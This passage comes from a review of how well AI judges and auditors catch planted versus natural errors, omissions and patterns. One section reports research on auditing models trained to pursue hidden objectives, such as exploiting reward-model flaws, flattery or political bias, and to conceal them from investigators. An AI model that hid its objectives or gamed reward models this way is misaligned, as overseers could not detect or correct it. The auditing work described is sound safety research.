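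Most of these results come from one GPT-family model, but the gap remained when the team ran two of the eight designs on a Gemini model. Paired discrimination was 0.95 and 0.96 on commissions, and 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions.

The better Gemini judge was much more useful on single notes than any of the eight GPT judges. It flagged 19% to 21% of the notes with an omission and 1% to 4% of the clean ones. The pipeline did only somewhat better, flagging 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the clean ones. When the researchers ran both methods on Gemini at the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%, the pipeline caught 22.1% of the omissions and the plain judge caught 16.5%.

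The finding that a plain judge can't usefully detect an omission in a single note therefore applies to the GPT model and the settings in the study, not to AI judges in general. Reasoning may account for some of the difference between the two models, because users can't turn it off in the Gemini model.

### Omissions that nobody planted

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied natural omissions in chatbots' answers to medical questions. For 540 answers, clinicians had recorded what was missing. For another 1,281, clinicians had written criteria for a complete answer, and GPT-4.1 had decided whether each answer met them. Three models judged the answers, using several kinds of prompt.

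The judges' AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. Clinicians using the judges to catch 90% of the incomplete answers would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers.

DeLucia and colleagues also found that better prompts mostly shifted the threshold for flagging answers. With worked examples and an instruction to look for missing information, Llama 3.3 caught 47% of the incomplete answers in the larger set, up from 4%. Its AUC also rose, from 0.53 to 0.63, so it didn't improve only by flagging more answers. But across all the models and prompts they compared, adding examples and this instruction changed the AUC by only about 0.02 on average.

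Even when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they named the same omission only 25% of the time, and in 30% of cases they named entirely different ones. A language model made these comparisons, so the figures are approximate. A clinician objected that one answer about weightlifting in pregnancy didn't advise against weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge objected that it didn't explain when to stop exercising and seek care. Comparing only their verdicts would count this as agreement, even though the judge missed the omission the clinician found.

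With the simplest prompt, judges showed no sign of having noticed the omission in 77% of the cases where they wrongly accepted an incomplete answer. Adding examples and the instruction lowered this share to 50%, but the judges then more often noticed an omission and dismissed it as unimportant. This is further evidence that a judge can miss an omission either by not noticing it or by giving it too little weight.

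The study also shows a limit of the list-and-check method. When the judges wrote their own checklist for each question in the smaller set, the AUC was about 0.50, no better than chance. Unlike a transcript, which contains the facts that a note should record, a patient's question doesn't contain the facts that a good answer needs, so a model that doesn't know about a danger will leave it out of its checklist. With the clinicians' criteria, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.93, but the researchers excluded this result because the correct labels came from the same criteria.

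The study supports the finding that judges are bad at detecting omissions. It can't show that omissions are harder to catch than false statements, because it didn't include false statements for comparison.

A judge also needs to see the source if there is one. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes an answer in which an AI system declined to guess, seemingly because it lacked information. The judge flagged the answer only after seeing the three passages the system had worked from. A judge that cost 10 to 17 times as much did not make up for the missing source.

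### Recognising an answer and producing it

The list-and-check method depends on having a complete list, and models are worse at making lists than at checking them. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two abilities on problems whose complete set of acceptable answers the researchers could establish without an AI judge. From the smallest to the largest model in the Qwen2.5 family, scores for judging whether a given answer was acceptable rose from 0.60 to 0.77, and scores for listing all the acceptable answers rose from 0.26 to 0.48. The gap between the two narrowed only from 0.34 to 0.29.

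This is independent evidence for part of Fox and colleagues' explanation. It doesn't rely on clinical notes or on a language model to determine what is correct, and the researchers found a similar gap in other model families. A reviewer can check an answer it is given, but it has to come up with a missing answer itself before it can notice the omission.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* reports that omissions are six to seven times less detectable than wrong entries. This is a problem when one model writes an answer key and another reviews it. The reviewer will remove some wrong entries but seldom add missing ones, so the key can become less complete with each review.

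## Tests with planted patterns and planted model behaviours

An omission leaves no text to point to, but it is confined to one document. Reviewers should also notice some patterns that are spread over many documents, none of which is wrong. Suppose five in every thousand customers who write to a clothing shop mention a rash. Each comment is reasonable, so a reviewer who checks them one by one for errors will flag nothing. A reviewer could miss a chatbot's habit of flattering everybody for the same reason, because any single compliment may be ordinary politeness.

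An experimenter can plant a pattern by adding comments that share a complaint, generating data from a chosen rule, or training a model to behave in a certain way. Recall is the share of planted patterns that the reviewer reports. A reviewer who describes three of five planted themes has a recall of 60%, regardless of how many comments each theme appears in.

### Themes that never reach the reader

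People often look for themes by reading a sample. Suppose an experimenter plants five themes in the shop's very large file of comments, and an analyst reads 200 comments chosen at random. If a share p of all comments mentions a theme, the probability that the sample contains no mention of that theme is (1 − p)²⁰⁰.

| Planted theme | Share of comments | Expected number in the sample | Chance of none | Chance of fewer than three |
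|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late delivery | 20% | 40 | practically zero | practically zero |
| Rude staff | 5% | 10 | 0.004% | 0.2% |
| Wrong size sent | 2% | 4 | 1.8% | 24% |
| Double charge | 1% | 2 | 13% | 68% |
| Skin rash | 0.5% | 1 | 37% | 92% |

An analyst who recognised every theme from a single comment would still find only 4.5 of the five on average, a recall of 90%. If the analyst needs three similar comments to notice a theme, average recall falls to 63%, even with perfect attention.

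The experimenter knows which comments mention which theme, so she can look up what each analyst's sample contained. If a theme was absent from the sample, the miss was due to sampling. If it was present and the analyst didn't report it, the miss was due to inattention, or to a decision that the theme didn't matter. Recall for a theme is

[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] × a,

where n is the number of comments in the sample and a is how often an analyst reports the theme when the sample contains it.

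Suppose 100 analysts read separate samples, and 30 of them report the rash. About 63 of the samples would have contained a rash comment, so a is 30/63, or 48%. If 30 of the 100 report late delivery, a is 30%, because every sample contained it. Recall is 30% for both themes, but the analysts were worse at noticing or mentioning late delivery when it was in their sample.

The remedies also differ. Reading 598 comments instead of 200 would raise the chance of seeing at least one rash comment from 63% to 95%, but it wouldn't help an analyst who skims past such comments. The same calculation applies to an AI tool that puts only a sample of the data in its prompt.

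### Matching descriptions by meaning

A matcher has to compare meanings to tell whether a reviewer found a planted pattern. It can't just check whether the reviewer pointed to the right passage, as it can for a planted error, because a pattern has no single passage and people can describe it in many ways. For example, "The new shirts irritate the skin" and "several buyers report itching" describe the same theme but have no important words in common. "Buyers love how the new shirts feel on the skin" shares more words with the first description but means the opposite.

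*Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced SynD5, an early test of this kind. It consists of 300 generated pairs of text collections, and the collections in each pair have a known difference and a more conspicuous, distracting one. A language model judged whether a system's description meant the same as the known difference.

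Matchers of this kind can be too strict as well as too lenient. DiscoveryBench, another test of finding patterns in data, uses a language model to compare a system's hypothesis with the correct one and give a score from 0 to 100. *GenoMAS* (2025) reports that the matcher gave the correct hypothesis only 85 when comparing it with itself. A perfect answer therefore loses 15 points, although the paper calls this well calibrated. The score also varied by about 5 points between runs. Anyone using such a matcher can make the same check by submitting the planted description, and then a paraphrase of it.

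### Planted rules in artificial data

In *HypoBench*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) planted rules in artificial datasets on five topics, including college admissions and presidential elections. For example, a college might admit students with an A in maths and reject the rest. A language model described each case in writing from its features, and the system under test had to work out from the descriptions and outcomes which features mattered and how.

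The score is the share of true features the system finds, multiplied by the average correctness of the relationships it states for them. A system that finds three of five features and gets the relationships half right scores 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. One that finds all five but scores 0.3 on the relationships also gets 30%, so the two parts are worth reporting separately. Wrong rules don't lower the score, so it measures only recall.

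The researchers tested four models with HypoGeniC, a method that keeps a list of hypotheses and writes new ones when the existing ones fail on difficult examples. With one relevant feature and no complications, the best model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 93.8% and GPT-4o-mini scored 75.0%. The researchers then made the task harder in three ways:

- They flipped some outcomes at random, up to 30% of them. DeepSeek's score fell to 40.0% and GPT-4o-mini's to 36.2%.
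- They added up to ten irrelevant features. The scores fell to 38.3% and 41.7%.
- They made the rule depend on combinations of features. Two-step rules caused little trouble, and Llama's score even rose from 87.5% to 100%. With three or four steps every model did much worse, and the best scored 38.8%.

These models are well out of date, so the percentages matter less than what made them fall. Noise is probably the most relevant of the three for anyone reading feedback, because real customers who have the same bad experience don't all complain about it.

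Some of the recall at the easy levels came from guessing. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to propose rules from a description of the task alone, with no data, all four scored above 50% on the easiest versions of two topics, college admissions and shoe sales. On elections and personality they scored below 20%. A model can guess without data that colleges favour good grades, so planting a pattern that anyone would expect can overstate how well a system finds patterns in data. The no-data run serves the same purpose as a clean twin here, because it shows how often the system reports the pattern without having seen it.

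The researchers also reversed the admission rules, so that the college admitted students with an F in maths. Every model except GPT-4o-mini still found the simplest reversed rules, but average scores fell below 15% as the rules became more complex. These scores may understate the models' ability to find patterns, because the reversed rules contradict normal admissions practice. A rule about something neutral, such as the colour of the application folder, would avoid both this problem and the opposite one, which arises when the rules match normal practice.

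Two people scored 100 pairs of hypotheses to check the matcher. The matcher agreed with them fairly well on whether a feature was the right one (kappa 0.71). On the relationships, its weighted kappa was 0.64, compared with 0.86 between the two people, so the relationship half of the score is less reliable.

### Finding the variable but misdescribing the pattern

*Searching for What Matters* (2026) introduces OpenHypBench, a newer and larger test that gives systems less help. A system receives a table with between one and ten million rows and an outcome to explain, such as whether a customer leaves, but no hint about which of the roughly 50 to 65 variables matter. The 15 tables contain 351 planted causal relationships, along with decoy variables that are correlated with the outcome but don't affect it.

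The best system, the research team's own HypAgent, found 179 of the 351 relationships, a recall of 51%. The best recall among the other eight methods was 40%. In 53 of the 172 relationships that HypAgent missed, it never identified a relevant variable. In 87 it did, but got the form of the relationship wrong, and in the other 32 it got the size of the effect wrong by more than 10%.

Recall therefore depends heavily on how much of the pattern a description has to get right.

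| A match requires | HypAgent's recall |
|---|---|
| A relevant variable | 85% |
| The right form as well | 60% |
| The right form and size of effect | 51% |

All three figures are valid, but they measure different things. A shop that wants to know whether anything is wrong with its shirts could use the first. To decide which batch to recall, it needs a description that states the right conditions, and the first figure would badly overstate how often it gets one.

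An experimenter might count true patterns that nobody planted as false alarms, as happened to Carla's correct findings under Ann's labels. The OpenHypBench team can avoid this because it has the program that generated the data. It tests each proposed relationship by changing the variable in the simulation and measuring what happens to the outcome, so a correct proposal counts towards precision even if nobody planted it. By this test, 47% of HypAgent's proposals were correct. Real customer comments have no such program, so a person has to check whether each unplanted theme is really there.

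Strong patterns can also hide weak ones. After each discovery, HypAgent removes the variation that the discovery explains and searches what is left. When the team switched this step off, the number of duplicate hypotheses rose by 69% and recall fell by 12 points. The shop's analyst could similarly set aside every comment about late delivery before looking for more themes. This seems worth trying, though the experiment didn't test whether it works for people.

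### Known groups that nobody planted

Some researchers avoid the labour of building artificial data by using data that is already sorted into groups. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) wanted to warn people about the kinds of question that a language model tends to get wrong, and needed to know whether software can discover those kinds. They used questions that already had labels, including 4,900 school maths problems, each labelled with one of 49 curriculum standards. If a model got at least a third of the questions under a label wrong, that label counted as a known failure pattern. On the maths problems, GPT-3.5 had five such patterns and GPT-4o had one.

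Four methods then generated descriptions of possible patterns in the models' answers, and another language model rated how well each known pattern matched the closest description, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). The study calls the average rating "recall", but it isn't the share of patterns found. An average of 3 could mean that every pattern scored 3, or that half scored 5 and half scored 1.

The simplest method, which gives a language model all the wrong answers and asks what they have in common, mostly averaged between 3 and 4.5. A more elaborate method, IntegrAI, groups similar questions before describing them and never averaged above 3.25. An earlier study found that IntegrAI's warnings didn't help people answer questions with a model's assistance. Stringham and colleagues suggest that poor descriptions were one reason.

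Using existing labels has the advantage that the errors are natural. But the labels show only that a model did badly on a group of questions, not what made those questions hard. If GPT-3.5 struggles with long numbers, for example, it will make errors under several curriculum standards, and a method that correctly reports "long numbers" will get a low rating. There may also be failure patterns that no label captures, so the test can't show what share of all patterns a method finds. Planting errors would solve both problems, but the errors would be artificial.

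Labels can also make the task too easy. On university and school maths questions from the benchmark MMLU, GPT-3.5 did badly enough in all five subjects for each to count as a failure pattern. A method could therefore score well by listing the questions' topics, without finding anything that distinguishes wrong answers from right ones. This may partly explain why the simplest method, which never sees the right answers, averaged 4.5 on this set, while a method that compares wrong answers with right ones (adapted from Zhong and colleagues) averaged 2.9.

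Stringham and colleagues also tested the warnings on 20 people, using descriptions from the earlier study. After reading them, 18 people were better at predicting when the model would fail. Everyone answered the same 20 questions before and after, and there was no comparison group without the warnings, so some of the gain may have come from thinking about the questions twice. People got much worse on a few topics. Their accuracy on machine-learning questions fell from 50% to 8%, apparently because they applied warnings meant for other questions. A vague description of a pattern can therefore make people's predictions worse, even if a matcher would give it partial credit.

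### A hidden objective in one model

The planted pattern can also be a tendency of an AI model. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic organised what they called an auditing game. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that one team trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and avoid revealing it. The objective was to exploit known flaws in reward models, which developers use to predict how highly people would rate an answer. Other teams, which didn't know the objective, then investigated the model by testing its behaviour, examining its internal workings and searching its training data.

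Three of the four investigating teams found the objective. The successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to it failed. Only one team worked without the data, so the game can't show how much of its failure was due to the missing data and how much to the team itself. Developers can search their own training data, but outside auditors often can't, which puts them closer to the position of the team that failed.

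A game like this measures recall on a single planted item, and investigators can't play again once they have learned the answer.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which can start afresh as often as needed. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

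Some copies learned their behaviour from sample conversations, and others from invented documents that described it. Many then admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained the copies further to conceal it. Half of the copies were trained only on examples of good concealment, while the rest were also shown examples of confessions to avoid. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting and two ways of training concealment gives 56 models.

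The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and in most conditions had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and a language model decided whether any of them described the planted behaviour. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

| Extra tool | Runs that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing a raw piece of text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
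| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of an answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Reports of conversations run by Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal state to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The first three tools worked only because a second model wrote a large and varied set of prompts for them. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, it did no better than with plain chat. It never used text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Claude Code similarly wrote no scripts when it reviewed papers with a short prompt.

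Extra information could also make the investigator miss a behaviour more often. With Petri's reports, the investigator noticed in 41 of 64 runs that a model gave in to mistaken users, up from 17. But it identified a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60, because it asked the model far fewer questions of its own, and many of those followed ideas from the reports. Without clean comparison runs, an experimenter would have noticed the improvement but not the decline.

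Sometimes the investigator had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. In one test, the planted behaviour was to become steadily more excited during a conversation. Petri's reports described exactly this, but the investigator attributed it to eagerness to please. HypAgent often failed in the same way, finding a relevant variable but getting the relationship wrong.

Allowing ten guesses makes success easier, because there is no penalty for nine wrong ones. Flattery and self-promotion are obvious guesses about any chatbot. Giving the investigator an unaltered Llama and comparing the investigator's ten guesses with each of the 14 behaviours would show how often it gets one right by luck. The averages might also be quite different for another 14 behaviours, even though there were 896 runs per tool, just as the *BMJ* results might be different for another nine errors in each paper.

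### Whether the behaviour is there, and only that behaviour

Training a model to show a planted behaviour is less predictable than changing a figure in a document, so Sheshadri and colleagues checked that every Llama-based model showed its planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. They also searched the investigation transcripts for behaviour they hadn't planted, and found that many of the models sometimes continued after finishing an answer and invented the user's next message. This happened because about 11% of the examples used to train half of the models to conceal their behaviour mistakenly had a user's message in place of the model's answer. An investigator that reported the invented messages would have been right but received no credit, because the team hadn't planted that behaviour. The team corrected the data, retrained the models and ran all the experiments again.

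*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter check to 13 AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts designed to trigger it, and at least 20 percentage points more often than the unaltered Qwen3-14B, after allowing for chance. Only seven passed. The 13 models appear to be the smaller, Qwen-based ones that Sheshadri and colleagues also released, so the result doesn't directly affect the success rates above, which come from the Llama-based models.

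A model that failed may still have the behaviour in a weaker form. But if the six that failed had lacked it entirely, a perfect investigator would have scored 54% on the 13 models, and an experimenter who trusted the labels would have blamed the investigator for the misses. As with planted errors, each planted behaviour needs to be tested against an unaltered model before anyone tries to find it.

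### How the planting affects the search

The investigator's success depended as much on how the researchers planted a behaviour as on which tool it used. Averaged over all tools, it succeeded in 51% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had seen only examples of good concealment. It succeeded in 22% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from conversations and had also seen examples of confessions to avoid. On those models, no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points.

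The best tool, text continuation, did especially well on the first group, succeeding 87% of the time. Those models had trained on thousands of documents describing their own behaviour, and prompting them to continue a text may simply lead them to reproduce some of that material. There would be no such documents for a behaviour that arose by accident in ordinary training.

Sheshadri and colleagues have similar doubts. They trained each behaviour into a finished model, and they cite evidence that such narrow training leaves traces that are easier to read than those of a behaviour that develops more diffusely. The original Llama also had quirks, so an investigator might report a real problem that wasn't planted. Since nobody knows which kind of training best imitates the concealed behaviour of a future model, they recommend testing each tool on several kinds. The gap between 51% and 22% supports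 this recommendation.

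## Whether planted misses predict real ones

The AuditBench investigator's success depended so much on how the researchers had planted a behaviour that it is not a safe guide to how well the investigator would find behaviour that arises by accident. Planted errors raise the same doubt, because a team that measures a judge's recall on them usually wants to know its recall on natural errors, which nobody planted. Transfer is the degree to which the first predicts the second.

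Recall on planted errors matches recall on natural ones only under strict conditions. Within each class of error, the planted ones must be as hard to catch as the natural ones, and the test must include every class that matters. Reviewers must also work as they do on the job, with the same source material and instructions, a similar share of faulty documents, and the same procedure for turning comments into decisions.

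In both astronomy projects, volunteers found a smaller share of the real planets and lenses than of the planted ones, and the researchers could identify what made the real ones harder to see. Such differences are usually harder to explain for errors in text.

### What a test might predict

Someone who uses a planted test may not need all of these conditions to hold.

| Result to carry over | What has to hold |
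|---|---|
| Absolute recall, such as "this judge catches 70% of errors" | All the conditions above, and the same mix of classes |
| A ranking of reviewers | Natural errors are harder or easier by a similar amount for every reviewer, and the mix of classes doesn't favour one of them |
| A list of blind spots | Natural errors of each class on the list are at least as hard to catch as the planted ones |
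| A threshold for flagging | Clean and faulty documents get similar scores in the test and in real work |

A ranking of judges based on planted errors can be wrong for real errors, even if each judge's recall within each class of error stays exactly the same. Suppose an experimenter plants 80 false statements and 20 omissions in clinical notes. Judge A catches 90% of the false statements and 20% of the omissions, so it finds 76 of the 100 errors. Judge B catches 70% of the false statements and 50% of the omissions, so it finds 66. If 60% of the errors in real notes are omissions and the rest are false statements, A will catch 48% of them and B will catch 58%.

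Blind spots found with planted errors should carry over to natural errors more easily than high recall does, because the planted errors only need to be no harder than the natural ones. A judge that misses nearly every crude deletion will probably miss subtle ones too, but high recall on crude deletions shows little about recall on subtle ones. Consistent with this, ordinary judges were close to chance on omissions that Fox and colleagues planted in clinical notes, and DeLucia and colleagues found that such judges did not do much better on natural omissions in medical answers.

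OpenAI's work on CriticGPT gives some support to the idea that a ranking of reviewers on planted errors carries over to real ones. Models beat contractors on both inserted and natural bugs, though the comparison on natural bugs measured which critique raters preferred.

### Planted errors in database answers

Text-to-SQL systems turn a question into an SQL database query, run it and write an answer. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) tested the confidence score that one such system uses to decide whether to show an answer, show it with a warning or withhold it. They founded the company that makes the system, and their results were unflattering to it.

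The score combines several checks. Simple programs check, for example, whether every table in the query exists. An AI judge (GPT-5 mini) looks for unsupported claims and unanswered parts of the question. The system also generates five answers to each question and measures how much they agree.

The researchers took correct answers to questions from BIRD, a public benchmark, and planted eight kinds of error, 60 of each. The unedited versions served as error-free controls. The table's last column counts only answers that the system hadn't withheld before the edit.

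| Planted error | Edited answers withheld | Clean twins withheld | Newly withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four kinds that programs check, such as a table that doesn't exist | 100% | 35–40% | all |
| Wrong time period | 90% | 42% | 32 of 35 (91%) |
| Wrong calculation, such as a sum for an average | 75% | 38% | 26 of 37 (70%) |
| Reversed meaning, such as lowest for highest | 75% | 33% | 29 of 40 (73%) |
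| Part of the answer missing | 70% | 33% | 28 of 40 (70%) |

The last four kinds depend on the AI judge. The system withheld 70% to 90% of those answers, but only 43.7% of the 410 wrong answers that the model produced on its own.

The system withheld a third or more of the clean twins, which complicates this comparison. It often did so because the judge objected to a side remark, such as one answer's claim, based on a single count, that a superpower "appears frequently in the dataset." Some planted errors therefore count as caught even though the system withheld the answer for an unrelated reason. The same is true of the natural errors, since the system also withheld 35.7% of the correct answers in the full set.

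Suppose the system would withhold 35.7% of wrong answers for such unrelated reasons. The errors themselves then account for another 8 percentage points, which is about 12% of the 64.3% it would otherwise have shown. For the planted errors in the last column, the share is 70% to 91%. Allowing for the controls makes the gap wider.

This estimate is rough, because a natural wrong answer has no error-free version to compare it with. Wrong answers also come from harder questions, on which the checks may behave differently. GPT-5.4 decided which answers were wrong, and when Venkat and Anjali later rebuilt the labelling procedure, the new procedure changed 114 BIRD answers from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong. If many of the 410 "wrong" answers were really right, the system was correct to show them. But the same calculation gives about 12% on a second run of BIRD and 11% on Spider, another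 benchmark, both with the more lenient labels, so mislabelling of this kind is unlikely to explain the gap.

A better explanation is that planted and natural errors arise differently. Every planted error started from an answer that the model had got right, so the edit usually left something that didn't fit the question. Many natural errors start with a misreading, and the rest of the answer is consistent with it. In a separate case, a user asked how many pounds of water an organisation had used each year. The system added up the weight of products that contain water, using tables designed to report what was in storage. The tables existed and the arithmetic was correct. Only someone who knew what the organisation meant by "used" could have spotted the error, and none of the eight kinds of planted error resembled it.

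Comparing the five answers doesn't help catch an error when they share the same misreading. For 107 of the 249 wrong answers on the second run of BIRD, at least four of the five gave the same result. Planting an error in only the displayed answer can't reproduce this, because the other four remain correct.

The planted test would also mislead someone who used it to decide which checks to keep. The program-based checks caught every planted error of their kind. But when the researchers added all the checks, including the judge's, to a simple measure of agreement on Spider, the system added warnings to or withheld 157 correct answers and 9 wrong ones that it had previously shown without a warning. It withheld no more wrong answers than before. Models seldom invent tables in these tidy databases, so even a check that catches every invented table finds few errors. Such a check might be worth having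 in a messier database, but neither benchmark tests that.

### Imitating natural errors

Studying natural errors and planting close copies of them may not fully solve this problem. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) found in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* that even very close copies may be easier to notice than natural errors.

Researchers trained three small language models to announce and correct errors in their own step-by-step work. One task was multiplying four-digit numbers. The researchers looked at the errors models made after training on correct solutions, then wrote a program to insert similar ones, such as a missed carry or a wrong digit. To test how well the program imitated real errors, they took 100 natural errors from each model and had the program generate 10,000 errors at the same step. Between 95% and 99% of the natural errors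 exactly matched a generated one.

The researchers then gave each trained model an unfinished solution that ended in an error, and checked whether the model's next line flagged a mistake. Some errors were inserted, and others were natural, made by a copy of the same model trained only on correct solutions. The model based on gemma-3 flagged 83% of inserted errors but only 20% of natural ones, even though the program could produce 99% of those natural errors exactly. The model based on Qwen2.5 flagged 100% of inserted errors and 78% of natural ones.

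Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to context. The program inserts errors at random places, while a model makes them at steps where it is prone to that mistake. A model that tends to drop a carry at some step presumably also tends to accept a line where someone else has dropped it.

These were tiny models correcting themselves, so we can't infer much from the drop about how large the difference would be for a current AI judge. But it points to a gap in the evidence on judges that review answers from their own model. Selvam and Ghosh found such judges no more lenient than others, but they tested this with false claims they had planted in the source documents. Those errors came from the documents rather than from any weakness of the model that repeated them, so a judge could treat them fairly and still overlook the mistakes it tends to make itself.

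### Natural errors in clinical notes

Fox and colleagues applied their omission detectors first to planted errors and then to natural ones. For a companion study, they had run three commercial note-writing products on the same 142 consultations. Of the 565 resulting notes, 31.3% contained at least one failure that the team could verify. The largest group of failures involved allergy and medication information that was missing or wrongly recorded. An experimenter might not think to plant some of the failures. For example, two of the three products recorded a physical examination in their notes on telephone consultations.

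None of the planted benchmark's thresholds for flagging a note worked on these notes. But the single call that lists facts and checks them kept its advantage once the team recalibrated it. It detected more errors than the best of the eight ordinary judges, at half that judge's false-alarm rate.

The single call's rule relied on clean notes getting a perfect score, as the benchmark's repaired notes nearly always did. Nobody has repaired the notes from commercial products, so many of them probably lose a point for something minor. A clinic that used the benchmark's rule would then flag far too many notes, even though the detector can distinguish good notes from bad ones.

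The list of verified failures is incomplete, and Fox and colleagues think the companion study probably undercounts omissions. If a detector finds an omission that the study missed, the comparison counts it as a false alarm, just as Carla got false alarms for the errors that Ann missed. The comparison also counts notes rather than individual failures, so a detector can get credit for flagging a faulty note for the wrong reason. When the fact-by-fact pipeline flagged a note with a verified omission, it named the omitted fact three quarters of the time. In the remaining cases, it may have found another real omission or raised a false alarm.

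### Defects that a judge noted but did not score

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied the AI judge built into their company's ordering assistant, which takes food and drink orders by chat for a coffee brand in Singapore. A test program played the customers. After each conversation, the judge scored the assistant, and a separate automatic gate determined whether the conversation passed.

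In one batch, people who read the transcripts found nine recurring problems, and the gate had caught two of them (22%, with an interval from 6% to 55%). The gate had passed every conversation in a batch of 100, in which people confirmed 23 defects.

The judge detected more problems than these figures suggest. It scored whether the assistant understood what the customer wanted, kept to the brand's tone of voice, and personalised its replies. It could also write a note about a suspected bug. In 220 conversations it wrote 125 such notes, of which 114 described trouble with confirming an order or with the contents of the cart. It had no score for either problem, and in 113 of those 114 cases it marked the assistant down for tone of voice. Neither the notes nor the scores affected the gate, which failed a conversation only if the assistant crashed, gave no response or broke one of a few fixed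 rules.

An experimenter who planted a wrong item in the cart and then read the judge's notes might therefore conclude that the system has high recall, but recall measured at the gate would be zero. The Rogan-Gladen correction couldn't correct an estimate based on this gate. Because the gate never flags anything, its sensitivity is 0 and its specificity is 1, so the formula divides by zero. Venkat and Anjali saw a milder version of the same problem. Their judge detected 58 of the 60 wrong calculations, but the system still showed 11 of those 58 answers without a warning.

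Zhang and colleagues argue that the judge often detects the defects but the system discards its observations. They confirmed in the code that the system discards them. It is doubtful that the judge often detects the defects, because they didn't compare its notes with people's verdicts. The judge noted a possible bug in 57% of the conversations, while two people who independently labelled a sample of 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output found defects in 19% and 11%. If that sample resembles the 220 conversations, many of the judge's notes must have been false alarms, and connecting them to the gate would stop many good conversations.

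The study also shows that a planted test could easily leave out an important class of problem. Half of the 30 recurring problems concerned things the judge had no score for, such as keeping track of the order or remembering an allergy. In one scenario, the customer asks for the price of a flat white, asks two questions about coffee, and then says to confirm the order. A judge has to look back several messages to see whether the assistant confirmed the right thing. Planting wrong prices in single replies would not test this. The test program generated more conversations of this kind than real customers would, so the gate's recall in ordinary use could be higher.

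### Giving the judge the same material

A judge in a planted test usually receives the source document because the experimenter has it, but a judge in a product may see only the answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* measured how much seeing the source matters for catching natural errors.

Three judges read 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection in which people have labelled whether a document supports each claim. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, for which 0.5 is chance. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Supplying the document raised the score by about 0.2, while the choice of judge changed it by only about 0.02. A judge's score on a test that supplies the document is therefore almost no guide to how it will perform in a product that doesn't.

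The size of the effect depends on the material. For summaries of long documents, giving the judge the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700, apparently because the judge couldn't use so much text.

Recall alone can hide the benefit of showing a judge the source article, or even make the article look harmful. On news summaries, one judge caught 93% of the faulty sentences without the article and 84% with it. But it also flagged 80% of the correct sentences without the article, and only 31% with it. A planted test that counted only the errors caught would score the judge higher without the article.

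Extra material can also make a judge worse. When the researchers added a correct human-written summary, the judge went back to flagging 70% of the correct sentences, probably because it treated anything missing from that summary as an error. For questions with a single right answer, adding that answer to the source improved the judge slightly. Benchmarks often come with reference answers, and an experimenter should show them to the judge only if the judge will also have them in actual use.

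The matcher also has to be the same for planted and natural errors. On answers in which people had marked 562 errors, the judge's recall was 65% without the source and 91% with it under a lenient matcher, and 95% and 92% under a strict one. The strict matcher gave credit whenever the judge quoted the faulty words, and a judge that complains about most of the text will quote many of them. Someone who used a different matcher for each kind of error could find almost any degree of transfer.

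### What natural errors with expert labels can show

Comparing a judge's scores on benchmarks of inserted and natural errors doesn't work as a test of transfer. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) shows why, using both kinds of benchmark built by one team.

Two of the five datasets contain errors that language models made without being asked to. One has GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions, and the other has older models' arguments about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The remaining three datasets contain inserted errors in science, mathematics and computer programs. The team chose the medical questions so that GPT-4 got 80% of them wrong, and kept only the programs whose inserted bugs GPT-4 had failed to notice. If a judge does better on one dataset than another, the reason could be the subject, how the examples were selected, or whether the errors were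 inserted.

Experts also often disagree about natural errors. For 97 of the 319 medical questions, neither of the two clinicians who checked GPT-4's answer chose the official answer themselves, and the team set those questions aside. On the rest, a single clinician identified the same flaw as the reference description only 34% of the time. A judge's low score on natural errors may therefore partly reflect disagreement about what the error is, whereas an experimenter who inserts an error knows what changed.

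Discarding disputed cases introduces a bias of its own. In the arguments about law, surgery and Lojban, experts faulted 2,786 sentences, but the benchmark leaves out the 890 that only one expert faulted. The remaining errors are probably more obvious, so recall on them is likely to overstate recall on all natural errors.

The checkers' expectations also affect the labels. Partway through the medical work, the team told the clinicians that the model got only a fifth of these questions right. One clinician's agreement with the model then fell from 69% to 58%, while agreement among the others hardly changed.

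*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) asked experts to rate criticisms of papers, so it didn't need a list of errors. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

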